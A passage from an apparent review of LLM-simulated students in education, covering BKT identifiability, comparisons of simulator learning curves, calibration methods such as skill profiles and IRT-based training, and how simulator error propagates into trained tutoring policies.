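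The error doesn't disappear with more data about the student. As van de Sande (2013), in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model*, shows, a long run of wrong answers moves the mastery estimate towards a fixed value:

learning × (1 − guess) / (1 − guess − slip)

A tutor that used the simulated parameters would give a student who got every exercise wrong a 0.57 probability of having mastered the skill, compared with 0.11 using the real parameters.

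Two recent studies of language models that practise over many exercises use weaker tests. *TutorGym* (Weitekamp, Siddiqui and MacLellan, 2025) compares average error curves by eye. *CogEvolution* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) calculates how well a simulated curve fits a reference curve, and uses BKT only as a component of one rival method. Other tests cover even less practice. Scarlatos and colleagues estimate changes in knowledge from single messages, and *StudentSim* measures the response to a tutor's guidance.

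### Different students, same average curve

A comparison of average curves can't replace the full test, because different BKT parameters can produce the same curve. The algebra is short. In BKT, the share of students who still lack the skill at exercise n is (1 − initial mastery) × (1 − learning)^(n − 1). Each of them has a lower chance of success than a student with the skill, and the difference is 1 − slip − guess. The average accuracy is therefore

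1 − slip − A × (1 − learning)^(n − 1), where A = (1 − slip − guess) × (1 − initial mastery)

The level the curve approaches gives the slip value, the speed of its approach gives the learning value, and its starting distance below that level gives A. The curve can't separate guess from initial mastery, because they affect it only through A. With a slip of 0.1, an initial mastery of 0.30 and a guess of 0.20 give A = 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and an initial mastery of 0.183 and a guess of 0.30 give the same value (0.6 × 0.817 = 0.49). A simulated class could therefore know much less than the real one, guess correctly more often, and still match its learning curve at every point.

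Beck and Chang (2007), in *Identifiability*, presented three sets of BKT parameters that produced the same performance curve but implied different amounts of knowledge. They concluded that BKT was not identifiable, meaning that more than one set of parameters could produce the same pattern of data. Doroudi and Brunskill (2017), in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, replied that BKT is identifiable under mild conditions, using an existing result about hidden Markov models, the wider family to which BKT belongs.

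The disagreement disappears when the data are whole sequences of answers instead of averages. Van de Sande had already pointed out that the guess parameter affects the mastery estimate differently after a right answer than after a wrong one, so no change in initial mastery can reproduce its effect in both cases. The table shows this for the two sets of parameters above. Its last row adds a class in which everyone has the same chance of success on a given exercise, regardless of how they did on the previous one.

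| Class | Right on exercise 1 | Right on exercise 2 | Right on 2 after a right answer on 1 | Right on 2 after a wrong answer on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial mastery 0.30, guess 0.20 | 41% | 46% | 68% | 30% |
| Initial mastery 0.183, guess 0.30 | 41% | 46% | 58% | 38% |
| Same chance for everyone | 41% | 46% | 46% | 46% |

All three classes could follow the same average curve throughout practice. But in the last class, no student ever masters the skill while others still lack it, so an adaptive tutor would have no differences in mastery to adapt to. Prompting a model to get 41% of first exercises and 46% of second exercises right could produce this class.

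Telling the classes apart takes a fair number of students. With the parameters in the first row, 28% of students get both exercises right, compared with 24% in the second. If each class had 100 students, this 4-point difference would have a standard error of about 6 points. Longer sequences help, but small datasets can still leave the parameters very uncertain even though the model is identifiable in principle.

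The conditions also fail for a simulator whose accuracy doesn't change with practice, such as a language model that ignores its earlier attempts and gets 90% of exercises right throughout. BKT fits this pattern equally well if everyone has the skill from the start, with a slip of 0.1, or if nobody ever has it, with a guess of 0.9. In the first case, the learning value can be anything because everyone already has the skill. Researchers should therefore check that a simulator's accuracy changes with practice before interpreting its fitted learning value.

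Doroudi and Brunskill describe a separate problem, in which the best-fitting parameters contradict the meaning of the model. For example, students without a skill might appear to do better than students with it. They show that this can happen when the data come from a learning process other than the one BKT assumes. A language model's simulated answers quite likely come from such a process, so odd parameters may mean that BKT is the wrong description of the simulator. The held-out predictions in step 5 would still show whether those parameters are useful for real students.

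### Learning from examples in TutorGym

TutorGym connects AI models to existing tutoring programs, so the models can work through the same steps as students and receive the same feedback. Weitekamp and colleagues used it to run Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o through 30 tutors, five times each, and compared their errors with those of 192 human learners.

At each step, the model received the current screen state and chose an action, such as typing a number into a box. The tutor marked the action right or wrong, and the program added the step, the action and the mark to the model's next prompt as an example. This is in-context learning, which changes the prompt but leaves the model's weights the same. The prompt had room for about 20 to 30 screen states, and when it was full the program dropped the oldest.

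The error rates of both models fell over successive problems and stayed close to the average human rate. Before this, according to Weitekamp and colleagues, only simulated learners built on explicit theories of learning had produced human-like learning curves in such tutors.

The researchers doubt that this counts as learning. Nothing in the model changes permanently, and its training included more mathematics problems than a person solves in a lifetime. They suspect that the model could already do the mathematics and that the examples mainly show it where to enter answers and in what order. In a related test without a record of earlier attempts, GPT-4o chose a correct next step in these tutors only 71% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Haiku 50%. An unfamiliar interface could account for many of those errors.

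Real students also have to learn the interface, so some of the human improvement may have the same cause. But anyone who uses the simulator to compare lessons needs to know whether the model is learning the interface or the mathematics. If its errors come from the answer boxes, a better explanation of fractions will hardly help it, and the simulator will overstate the benefit of a clearer screen layout. To test this, researchers could let the model practise first on easy problems in the same interface. If it then made almost no errors on the real material, its original learning curve had little to do with mathematics.

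The comparison is also coarse. Weitekamp and colleagues treated each element of the interface as one skill and averaged over all skills in all 30 tutors, so a model that learned far too fast in one tutor and far too slowly in another could still match the overall curve. The tutors had between about 3 and 10 problems each, and as few as five people reached the last problem in a tutor. Weitekamp and colleagues call the similarity qualitative and do not quantify it.

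### CogEvolution and the flat curve

CogEvolution seems to show the opposite for ordinary language models. Zhang and colleagues collected six months of data from 1,245 eighth-grade students and compared the learning curves of several simulators over 100 practice opportunities. The error rates of ordinary models given persona prompts barely fell, and the paper concludes that such models do not learn from practice.

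The studies may have tested different things. TutorGym gave its models a record of their attempts and the tutor's marks. The standard models in CogEvolution had persona prompts but, according to Zhang and colleagues, no mechanism for updating their state, so they would have started every exercise afresh, with no way to improve.

The simulator that Zhang and colleagues propose does have a mechanism for updating a simulated student's knowledge. It estimates how deeply the student is engaging with the exercise, on a four-level scale from passive to interactive, and retrieves memories of similar questions. When these memories don't explain the new question, a language model writes several hypotheses about it. The program picks one that is consistent with the question and close to what the student already knows, then moves the student's knowledge part of the way towards it, with a larger step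 when the student is more deeply engaged.

The table gives the score for each simulator's learning curve, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Simulator | Learning-curve score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B with a persona prompt | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o with a persona prompt | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with a persona prompt | 0.61 |
| PEERS, which combines BKT with a language model | 0.78 |
| CogEvolution | 0.92 |
| CogEvolution without its knowledge update | 0.51 |

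The paper defines these scores in two ways, so it is hard to tell what they measure. One definition is how well the simulator's curve fits a power law, a formula in which errors fall quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The other is how closely the simulator's curve matches the real students' curve.

Under the power-law definition, the score does not measure the speed of learning. A simulator whose error rate fell from 50.0% to 49.5% in a perfect power-law shape would score 1. Under the other definition, the score for Llama 3 contradicts the description of its curve as nearly flat. The formula is 1 minus the ratio of the squared distance between the two curves to the squared distance between the human curve and its average. A flat curve cannot be closer to the human curve than that average is, so it scores 0 at best. A score of 0.45 would require a real decline in errors.

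The reference curve is also doubtful. Zhang and colleagues describe it as real student performance but add that it strictly follows the power law. Averages from real students would normally scatter around such a curve, so the line may be a smoothed or assumed version of the data. The curve is also unusually long. In the 26 datasets that Lee and colleagues examined, the median number of attempts at a skill ranged from 2 to 21.

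Individual learning may not follow a power law either. Lee and colleagues cite research by Heathcote and colleagues, who argued that the power law arises from averaging over people whose own curves are exponential. BKT's average curve is exponential. Van de Sande mentions a study of physics students that favoured the power law even for individuals, so the question remains open. A good fit to a power law is therefore weak evidence that a simulator learns as a person does.

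CogEvolution's curve owes much to its design, because a rule that moves knowledge part of the way towards a target tends to produce large gains early and small ones later. The result shows that a program built around a language model can generate a curve of the expected shape. It would take the full BKT test to establish whether the learning rate carries over to other skills, or whether the individual students behind the curve are realistic.

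### Predicting a student's next answer

To follow one student through a series of exercises, a simulator must predict from past answers what that student will get right next. *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues, 2026) compares language models on this task with specialised knowledge-tracing models, which are small neural networks that serve the same purpose as BKT but learn their own representation of a student's knowledge.

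The data were 64,000 answers from 1,600 students on an online learning platform. Each model received a student's earlier answers (at least ten) and predicted whether the next one would be right. The specialised models had trained on 512,000 answers from other students.

| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| LLM KT (specialised, uses question texts) | 72.8% |
| SAKT (specialised) | 72.7% |
| DKT (specialised) | 71.8% |
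| Llama 1B, fine-tuned on student answers | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.6% |
| Llama 1B, prompted only | 33.5% |

Students answered 66.5% of the questions correctly, so a program that always predicted that the student would answer correctly would have matched or beaten every prompted language model. Llama 1B's score reflects a failure to follow instructions more than poor judgement. The model often did not reply in the required format, and its score is exactly what always predicting a wrong answer would give.

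Fine-tuning brought the same small model to within two points of the best specialised one, which suggests that data from real students matter more here than the type of model. But four million predictions a year would cost less than $2 with any specialised model and between about $1,200 and $25,000 with a language model.

The comparison has limits. Most of the researchers work for Eedi. They tested only small or inexpensive language models, so the results may not hold for the strongest ones. The specialised models did not include BKT. The test questions also appeared in the training data with other students' answers, which favours the trained models. Two of the three specialised models identify questions only by number, so they could not handle a new question.

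The simulator should draw each answer at random with the predicted chance of success, even though it would then agree with the real student less often. As with correctness in the tutoring conversations, always predicting a right answer gives the best agreement with a student who is usually right, but a simulated student who followed those predictions would never make a mistake.

### Forgetting

Real students also forget skills between lessons, and there is much less evidence on whether simulators forget realistically. Some extended versions of BKT include a forgetting parameter, a fixed chance of losing the skill between one exercise and the next, which lowers the level a class can reach. With a learning value of 0.1 and a forgetting value of 0.02, the share of students who have mastered the skill settles at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.02), or 83%. With the guess and slip values used above, accuracy then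 levels off at 78% instead of 90%.

Pradhan and colleagues cite comparisons in which adding a forgetting parameter narrowed the gap between BKT and neural networks on several datasets. This is consistent with students forgetting, but the parameter can also improve predictions for other reasons, such as later exercises being harder. It also applies per exercise, regardless of the time between exercises, so a student has the same chance of forgetting over a five-minute break as over a summer holiday.

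A language model with the whole record of a student's practice in its prompt retains all of it, however much time is supposed to have passed. In TutorGym, the oldest examples disappeared only when the prompt ran out of space, and then they disappeared completely. Neither TutorGym nor CogEvolution compared simulated and real students after a delay. A direct test would have both groups practise a skill and return to it a week later, with the simulator told how much time had passed. It would then compare how far each group's accuracy fell and how quickly it recovered.

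## Calibration experiments: what brings simulators closer to real data?

Researchers have tried four ways to make simulators more like real people. They can describe a student's skills in the prompt, include the student's earlier answers in it, train the model on real responses, or have a separate program decide whether the answer will be right. The methods differ greatly in how much human data they need, which matters because a shortage of that data is often the reason for simulating people.

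### Explicit skill profiles

Yuan and colleagues recommend spelling out each simulated student's knowledge and gaps. Zhou and colleagues developed a six-step procedure for doing this, called Cognitive Diagnostic Profiling, and tested it on a well-known dataset in which 536 middle-school students answered 15 fraction-subtraction problems.

1. List the skills that the test requires. Here there are five: basic fraction subtraction, simplifying, separating the whole number from the fraction, borrowing from the whole number, and converting a whole number to a fraction.
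2. Treat each skill as either mastered or not, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible profiles.
3. Write each profile in words, with a fixed description for every mastered or missing skill.
4. Fill a class of 536 simulated students with these profiles.
5. Give the model one profile and all 15 problems, and ask for the exact answers that this student would write.
6. Mark the answers and fit the Rasch model to them.

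A student who has every skill except borrowing should get 6/7 − 4/7 right and 4 4/12 − 2 7/12 wrong. The prompt asks the model to predict these results as an experienced mathematics teacher instead of playing the student, as in the method of Jiang and colleagues.

Zhou and colleagues simulated three classes. In the random class, each student had a 50% chance of having each skill. In the informed class, each skill profile was as common as it was among the real students, as estimated by a statistical model that infers skills from right and wrong answers. The third class had no profiles, and the LLM predicted a typical student's answers.

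The table gives results for six of the eight model configurations, in the order no profile → random profiles → informed profiles. "Thinking" means the model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Rank correlation of difficulties | Typical error in difficulty | Typical error in share correct (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, thinking | 0.66 → 0.83 → 0.89 | 3.96 → 1.40 → 0.73 | 26 → 22 → 9 |
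| Gemini 3.0 Flash, thinking | 0.24 → 0.86 → 0.90 | 6.31 → 1.30 → 0.90 | 47 → 20 → 10 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, no thinking | 0.00 → 0.54 → 0.68 | 6.57 → 1.74 → 2.12 | 50 → 22 → 19 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking | 0.08 → 0.70 → 0.75 | 5.95 → 1.07 → 1.67 | 48 → 16 → 22 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.54 → 0.42 → 0.48 | 4.50 → 4.56 → 3.78 | 39 → 38 → 34 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.40 → 0.74 → 0.73 | 4.46 → 3.38 → 3.50 | 38 → 36 → 35 |

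Profiles also made the simulated students' abilities vary more. With Gemini 3.0 Flash (thinking), the standard deviation of ability rose from 0.22 without profiles to 0.91 with random profiles and 1.16 with informed ones, compared with 1 for the real students. The mean fell from 1.35 to −0.48 with random profiles and 0.16 with informed ones.

The informed version has an unfair advantage, because Zhou and colleagues estimated how common each profile was from the same 536 students they then compared its results with. They describe those results as an upper limit. For Gemini 3.0 Flash, this advantage matters less than it might seem, because the informed version mostly corrected the class's average ability. The model's item difficulties were on average 1.00 too high with random profiles and 0.38 too low with informed ones. Without these shifts, the typical errors would be nearly equal, at 0.83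 and 0.82. The difference between the rank correlations, 0.86 and 0.90, is also well within what chance could produce with only 15 items.

The fall from 6.31 is less dramatic than it looks. When almost every simulated student gets an item right, its estimated difficulty depends on a handful of failures, and if nobody fails, the estimate has no finite value. The share of correct answers is a steadier measure, and the typical error in that share fell from 47 points to 20 and then 10.

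A good profile doesn't help if the model can't simulate a student who fits it. When Qwen 3.5 27B simulated students with all five skills, they scored only about as well as the average human. DeepSeek's students instead scored 2.8 points out of 15 too high for their profiles, so the informed version, which gave a third of the class every skill, made the match worse.

Simulated students with the same profile also gave nearly identical answers. The 536 real students produced 267 different patterns of right and wrong answers across the test. Gemini 3.0 Flash (thinking) produced 52 with random profiles and 33 with informed ones, hardly more than the number of profiles, although the prompt mentioned that students with identical profiles vary. A third of the informed class had every skill, and a third produced the same pattern, which suggests that fully skilled students almost never made mistakes.

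Comparing total scores can miss this kind of fault. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared simulated psychiatric patients with real respondents who had the same total on a questionnaire. The two groups' answers to individual questions differed in ways that the distribution of totals did not reveal.

The fraction problems are also public, so the models may have seen them in training. Zhou and colleagues doubt that memorization explains the improvement, since the same models did badly without profiles, but they recommend repeating the experiment on unpublished tests.

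### Personas found in student data

Cognitive Diagnostic Profiling needs experts to write its skill list. In *MCQ Difficulty Prediction via Modeling Learner Heterogeneity Using Data-Driven Cognitive Profiling*, Krishnan and Savelka (2026) instead derived their profiles from data. They applied latent class analysis, which sorts people into hidden groups with similar answer patterns, to an Eedi dataset of 1.4 million answers from 4,918 students to 948 multiple-choice mathematics questions. Five groups scored best on a standard criterion that weighs fit against complexity.

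For each group, the researchers picked the five questions on which it did best relative to the other groups and the five on which it did worst. Claude Opus 4.5 used these questions to write a name and a description for the group. The "Conceptual Reasoner", for example, can explain why dividing by a fraction makes a number larger but can't calculate 2/9 ÷ 3/4.

Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then estimated how likely each kind of student was to choose each option in each question. For every question, the researchers calculated the mean, variance and range of the five probabilities of a correct answer. They trained a regression model to predict IRT difficulty from these figures and the question's topic.

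On questions left out of the regression's training data, the predictions explained 69% of the variance in difficulty, which implies a correlation of about 0.83. The best earlier method explained 53%, but in a different study with 327 questions, none with diagrams. Krishnan and Savelka used 900 questions and made new estimates of their difficulty, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the method.

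It is also unclear how much the personas contribute. Krishnan and Savelka did not run the same procedure with a single average student or with five invented personas. Either might have done about as well, since the regression corrects any consistent shift or stretch in the model's estimates. The regression also uses only the probability of the right answer, although the personas are meant to capture different kinds of mistakes.

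### Past answers in the prompt

A developer who has some of a student's earlier answers can put those in the prompt instead of a profile. The model then has to work out what the student knows and apply it to a new question. *Large Language Models for In-Context Student Modeling*, by Nguyen, Tschiatschek and Singla, explores this approach in visual programming, where students can go wrong in many more ways than on a multiple-choice test.

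*Simulating Student Interactions for Virtual Pretesting with In-Context Learning* (Thuy, Benedetto and colleagues, 2026) estimates the difficulty of exam questions through a pilot with simulated students ("virtual pretesting"). Some models could not use the earlier answers included in their prompts. Combining simulations from several models did reduce the typical error in estimated difficulty when the prompts contained relevant earlier answers. The reduction was up to 30%, compared with models that had no earlier answers and with single models that did.

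The 30% is a best case that required both the earlier answers and the combination of models. Thuy and colleagues conclude that the simulated students reproduce some patterns in real answers but that their agreement with real performance remains limited.

This fits the results of Bhattacharyya and colleagues, whose prompted models were also given earlier answers but did no better than always predicting success. The task is difficult partly because a short record contains little information. Under the Rasch model, an estimate of a student's ability from ten answers has a standard error of at least 0.63 logits. Perhaps only one or two of those answers involve any particular misconception.

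The method needs no training and no existing answers to the new question, but it does need records from real students on related questions. Its simulated class can only be as varied as the students in those records.

### Training on real responses

Training can use far more student data than fits in a prompt. Besides the fine-tuned simulators for tutoring conversations, two studies used IRT to train simulators that respond at a chosen level of ability.

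*SMART* (Scarlatos, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) used two datasets of written responses. One contained about 85,000 responses from American sixth-graders to 49 reading questions, and the other contained 10,834 first attempts by 246 college students at 50 Java programming problems. The researchers fitted an IRT model to the scores, then trained small Llama models to reproduce the response that a student of a given ability had written.

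These simulators followed the assigned ability only loosely, so SMART adds a round of preference optimization. Each training example is a pair of real responses to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. The IRT model determines the pairs.

Suppose a student of ability 1 answers a question of difficulty 0 correctly. Under the Rasch model, this student had a 73% chance of being right and a 27% chance of being wrong. The difference, 46 points, is above the threshold of 10, so SMART can pair the student's correct response with another student's wrong one and train the simulator to prefer the correct response at this ability. At ability −1 the chances are reversed, and a wrong response becomes the preferred one. (The reading questions allow partial credit and the programming scores are continuous, so the study used extensions of this model.)

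The researchers then measured the rank correlation between a simulated student's assigned ability and the score of its response. On the reading questions, the correlation rose from 0.45 to 0.73 with the 1-billion-parameter model and from 0.52 to 0.77 with the 3-billion-parameter model. On the programming problems, it rose from 0.17 to 0.59 with the smaller model and from 0.22 to 0.56 with the larger one. For untrained models given a description of the ability level, the correlation was about 0.

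Real scores also depend on luck and on what a particular student happens to know, so a realistic correlation is below 1 and a higher figure is not always better. The study gives no corresponding figure for real students. SMART's preference pairs could also make simulated students too predictable, because they leave out strong students' slips and weak students' lucky successes. For example, if the student of ability 1 answered wrongly, SMART would not pair that answer with a correct response, because the rejected response must be the less likely one.

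To estimate difficulties, the researchers generated 1,000 responses to each new question, with ability levels distributed like those of the real students. A second trained model scored the responses, and an IRT model turned the scores into difficulties. The table shows how well the larger simulator's estimates correlated with the real difficulties. The first row gives results without simulation, using the difficulty of the most similar known question, or the average of the five most similar for programming.

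| Method | Reading, correlation | Reading, rank correlation | Programming, correlation | Programming, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar known questions | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Prompt only | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Trained on responses | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Trained on responses and preference pairs (SMART) | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

The preference pairs made simulated students follow their assigned ability much more closely, but they improved only two of the four difficulty correlations with this simulator, compared with all four with the smaller one. Each test used only about ten questions at a time, so small differences mean little. The gain from ordinary training is clearer, especially in programming, where finding similar questions hardly worked.

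SMART overestimates the difficulty of some questions. Even its strong simulated students tended to list facts from the passage when a reading question required a summary of the main idea, which earned them only partial credit. SMART also can't estimate discrimination, because the researchers fixed every question's discrimination at 1.

Ormerod (2026), in *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, estimated discrimination. An item characteristic curve plots the chance of a correct answer against ability. Its position shows the item's difficulty, and its steepness shows the item's discrimination. The data were 754,000 answers to 275 multiple-choice questions from a sixth-grade English test.

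Ormerod first fitted a nominal response model to each question, which gives the chance of choosing every option instead of only the right one. For option i, the chance is

e^(aᵢ(θ − bᵢ)) / (the sum of the same expression over all the options)

Here each option has its own a and b, so one wrong option can attract mainly weak students and another mainly average ones.

Ormerod next divided the ability scale into 20 levels, labeled from "Critical" to "Exemplary", and trained Qwen3 models to give each answer option the probability that the nominal response model gave it at each level. For a new question, the trained model estimates the chance of a correct answer at every level. These 20 points trace the curve, so the method doesn't need simulated students to take the test.

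On questions left out of training, the 14-billion-parameter model's estimates correlated at 0.50 with the real difficulties and 0.45 with the real discriminations. A smaller language model trained to predict the values directly reached 0.24 and 0.06. The discrimination result is unusual. Chen and colleagues got no higher than 0.23 within exam levels from models without such training, though they used a different measure and different exams. Even so, estimates with a correlation of 0.45 can reduce the typical error by only about a tenth compared with giving every question the average discrimination. Ormerod considers the method useful for low-stakes screening, but not ready to replace piloting questions on real students.

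### Deciding correctness outside the language model

A program can also make the simulated student fail, regardless of what the language model knows. In *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response*, the program uses a map of 864 facts and procedural steps from an algebra textbook. For each of 379 SAT questions, researchers and a language model listed the facts and steps needed to solve it. A student profile, called a stochastic student knowledge graph, gives the chance that the student knows each fact or step.

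For every question, the program randomly determines whether the student knows each required step. A known step still fails 5% of the time, like a slip in BKT. One failed step makes the answer wrong. If a solution has three steps and the student has a 60% chance of knowing each, the chance of completing all three is (0.60 × 0.95)³, or about 19%. After the program chooses the answer, a language model writes an explanation to match it.

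The simulated near-expert got 85% of the questions right, the average student 58% and the struggling student 44%, a much wider range than any prompting method produced. The errors were also distributed more plausibly than random errors. A student with weak foundations had an error rate 22 points higher on the weakest skill than on the others, compared with 6 points when the same number of errors was placed at random.

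But the study contains no data from real students. The researchers chose the five profiles by hand, and other design decisions had large effects. For example, letting simulated students succeed without knowing definitions raised accuracy by 14 to 20 points. Oddly, a simulated student with strong basics and weak advanced skills did worse on questions that mixed the two kinds of material (48%) than on purely advanced ones (63%), because longer solutions have more steps that can fail.

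The program can link a failed step to the wrong option that mistake would produce. This may be its most useful feature for training tutors, but it determined the answer in only 19 of 1,895 cases. In most other failures, the program chose a wrong option at random.

### Choosing between the methods

The correlations in these studies come from different tests, so we can't use them to rank the methods. The table compares what each method requires and where it improved agreement with real people.

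| Method | Human input | What a new question requires | Improved agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill profiles (Zhou and colleagues) | List of skills; optionally, how common each profile is | Skills that are on the list | Spread of ability, item difficulty and, for some models, average ability |
| Data-driven personas (Krishnan and Savelka) | 1.4 million answers and hundreds of known difficulties | The question and its topic | Item difficulty |
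| Past answers (Thuy and colleagues) | Students' answers to other questions | Related questions in the records | Item difficulty, with several models combined |
| SMART (Scarlatos and colleagues) | Thousands of scored responses | The question and an automatic scorer | Item difficulty |
| Reconstructed curves (Ormerod) | 754,000 answers to 275 questions | The question | Item difficulty and, weakly, discrimination |
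| Knowledge graph (*From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response*) | Hand-checked map of facts and steps | A hand-checked list of the steps in its solution | Not tested against people |

A test maker with no response data could start with skill profiles, which cost about $4 per 100 simulated students with Gemini 3.0 Flash (thinking). A testing programme with a large archive of responses can train a simulator on it. The archive may not have to be huge, since SMART's smaller simulator improved greatly over prompting with only a quarter of the programming data (1,636 responses). None of the trained simulators has been tested on a new subject or a different population, so the evidence for transfer covers only new questions from the same test or course.

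A language model may be able to help estimate a question's difficulty without answering as a student. *Synthetic Student Responses* (2026) uses a language model to extract features of each mathematics question, combines them with other features of the question to model how students respond, and estimates difficulty from the modelled responses. Having the model answer as a student is worth the extra work if the answers also provide something a difficulty estimate can't, such as realistic mistakes.

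These experiments provide little evidence that calibrated simulators make the same errors as real students. Zhou and colleagues collected exact answers but marked them only as right or wrong. Krishnan and Savelka's model estimated a probability for every wrong option, but their regression did not use those probabilities. Ormerod trained on the wrong options but reported accuracy only for difficulty and discrimination. All of these simulators also represent a student at one moment, so the experiments do not calibrate how fast simulated students learn.

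### The circularity objection

A simulator that learns from an IRT model can at best reproduce what that model contains. If 200 real students answer a question, the estimate of its difficulty has a standard error of about 0.16. A simulator fitted to this estimate could generate 100,000 answers, and refitting the IRT model to those answers would give a standard error below 0.01. But the new estimate would still contain the original error, because the simulated answers add no information about real students.

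SMART also inherits IRT's assumptions. IRT treats a person's answers as independent once ability is known. Real students' answers may not be, for example when someone misreads a passage and gets both questions about it wrong. SMART's simulated students can't make such linked mistakes because it generates each response separately, using the question and an ability value. Two simulated students of the same ability also can't differ in a stable way, with one weak at fractions and the other at algebra. IRT would then fit the simulated data better than the real data, and a developer might mistake the good fit for evidence of realism.

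The full BKT test has the same problem. If a developer filled a knowledge graph with probabilities from BKT, the simulated students would have realistic BKT parameters by design. They would pass the test about as well as BKT itself, and the result would provide no evidence about the language model that writes their explanations.

The objection is weaker for new questions. An IRT model fitted to old answers has no difficulty estimate for a question that nobody has answered, whereas a language model can read the question and use what it learned from similar ones. Results on questions left out of training are therefore evidence that simulators add something to an IRT model. Simulators also add written responses, since an IRT model can predict a score but can't write an essay or a program that would earn it.

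Ormerod's second experiment shows that the student simulation itself may contribute little. It used medical exam questions for which only the difficulties were available, so Ormerod generated the "students" in the training data entirely from a formula, which converted each difficulty into response curves by assuming that all wrong options were equally popular. The best model still predicted the difficulty of new questions slightly better than using the average difficulty did (a typical error of 0.288, compared with 0.31), and about as well as an earlier ensemble of models (0.292).

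How much the inherited assumptions matter depends on what the simulator is for. *Accurate Predictions in Education with Discrete Variational Inference* (2025) predicted students' answers to mathematics questions from one ability per student and one difficulty per question. Adding a separate ability for each topic, such as algebra or geometry, did not improve the predictions. A simulator that predicts right and wrong answers may therefore lose little by inheriting a simple model, but it also has little room to do better. It should at least match the simple model on questions that already have real answers before anyone pays for a language model.

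A fair test of what a simulator adds would compare its answers with raw answers from new students, on features that the fitted model leaves out. If the simulator was trained on right and wrong marks, researchers could check whether its simulated students choose the same wrong options as real students, and whether they miss both questions in a similar pair as often as a real class does.

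## Theory: how simulator error reaches the trained policy

Training a tutor on a simulator carries the simulator's errors into the tutor's teaching decisions. This training produces a policy, the rule or model that determines what the tutor does next, such as setting another exercise, giving a hint or moving on.

When a tutoring policy is trained by reinforcement learning, the simulated student is its environment, and errors in the simulation affect the policy in two ways. The student's replies determine which situations the policy is trained on, so a tutor trained on students who never get confused gets no practice in dealing with confusion. The replies often determine the reward too, so if simulated students succeed whatever the tutor does, bad teaching is rewarded as much as good teaching.

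### A mastery target set in simulation

Suppose real learners start with an initial mastery of 0.3 and have a BKT learning value of 0.1. A simulator has the right initial mastery but a learning value of 0.3. The developer wants the smallest number of exercises that brings 95% of students to mastery. After n exercises, the share who still lack the skill is

0.7 × (1 − learning)^n

In simulation, the share of learners who lack the skill falls to 4% after 8 exercises, so the policy sets 8. Among real learners, 30% still lack the skill at that point, and getting to 95% mastery would take 26 exercises. Training the policy longer would not help, because 8 is the correct number for the simulated learners. If the simulator's learning value were instead too low, at 0.05, the policy would waste time by setting 52 exercises, twice as many as real learners need.

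Simulator error affects a tutor less if the tutor adapts to each student's answers, because real answers correct part of the error. Suppose the guess value is 0.2, the slip value is 0.1, and a student gets the first exercise wrong and the next two right. BKT gives a 96% chance of mastery with the simulator's learning value, so the tutor moves on, but the chance is 83% with the real value.

In *Using Data from Real and Simulated Learners to Evaluate Adaptive Tutoring Systems*, González-Brenes and Huang (2015) use a similar calculation to evaluate tutors without a trial. They fit a knowledge-tracing model to real students' answers and generate simulated students from it. They then count the exercises each simulated student needs before the predicted chance of a correct answer passes a threshold, and measure how well that student does afterwards. The forecast depends entirely on the fitted parameters,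 so if those came from the fast-learning simulator above, the method would predict too little practice, and the mistake would not show in the output.

### What different faults would teach

If simulated students are too able, the policy learns to skip the basics, set hard problems and stop early. Good explanations also add little to its reward, since the students would have succeeded anyway. When explanations take up teaching time, the best policy in simulation may be to give none.

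If the simulated students are too similar, one pace and one style of explanation suit almost all of them. The policy then gains little from finding out what a particular student knows. Struggling students may appear so rarely that teaching them badly hardly lowers the average reward.

When a simulated student makes random errors, a tutor trained on it gains little from diagnosing them. A simulator that errs at random 40% of the time will get the same question right on a second try 60% of the time, so "try again" looks like good teaching, although a student with a real misconception would probably repeat the mistake. Simulators that correct themselves after any feedback have a similar effect. With GPT-OSS-120B as the simulated student in the experiment by Do and colleagues, a tutor rewarded for corrections would gain only three percentage points by explaining the student's actual error instead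 of asking for another try.

### A bound on the sim-to-real gap

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a policy performs with simulated people and with real ones. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove an upper limit on it for conversations of H turns. The policy's return is its expected total reward over the conversation. If R is the largest possible reward per turn, positive or negative, then

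|real return − simulated return| ≤ R × (H × δ₁ + (H − 1) × δ₂ + … + 1 × δ_H)

Each δ is the simulator's error at one turn. It adds up the absolute differences between the real and simulated probabilities of every reply the person could give, then averages this sum over the conversations that the policy has with real people. For example, if a real student answers correctly 60% of the time and a simulated one 62.5% of the time, the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer are each off by 0.025, so the error is 0.05.

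The proof bounds how far real and simulated conversations drift apart. They start from the same point, and each turn adds at most its own error to the drift. An error can affect the reward at its own turn and every later one, so in a ten-turn conversation an error in the first turn counts ten times and an error in the last turn counts once. With an error of 0.05 at every turn and a maximum reward of 1 per turn, the gap in total reward is at most 0.05 × (10 + 9 + … + 1) = 2.75. Doubling the conversation to 20 turns raises the limit to 10.5, almost four times as much.

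The true gap will usually be much smaller, because the bound assumes that every wrong reply shifts the reward by the maximum amount, that these shifts all have the same sign, and that a conversation never recovers once it has gone off course. If rewards run from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1, the bound halves to about 1.38. If the only reward comes at the end of the conversation, the bound is 0.5 and grows linearly with the number of turns instead of quadratically.

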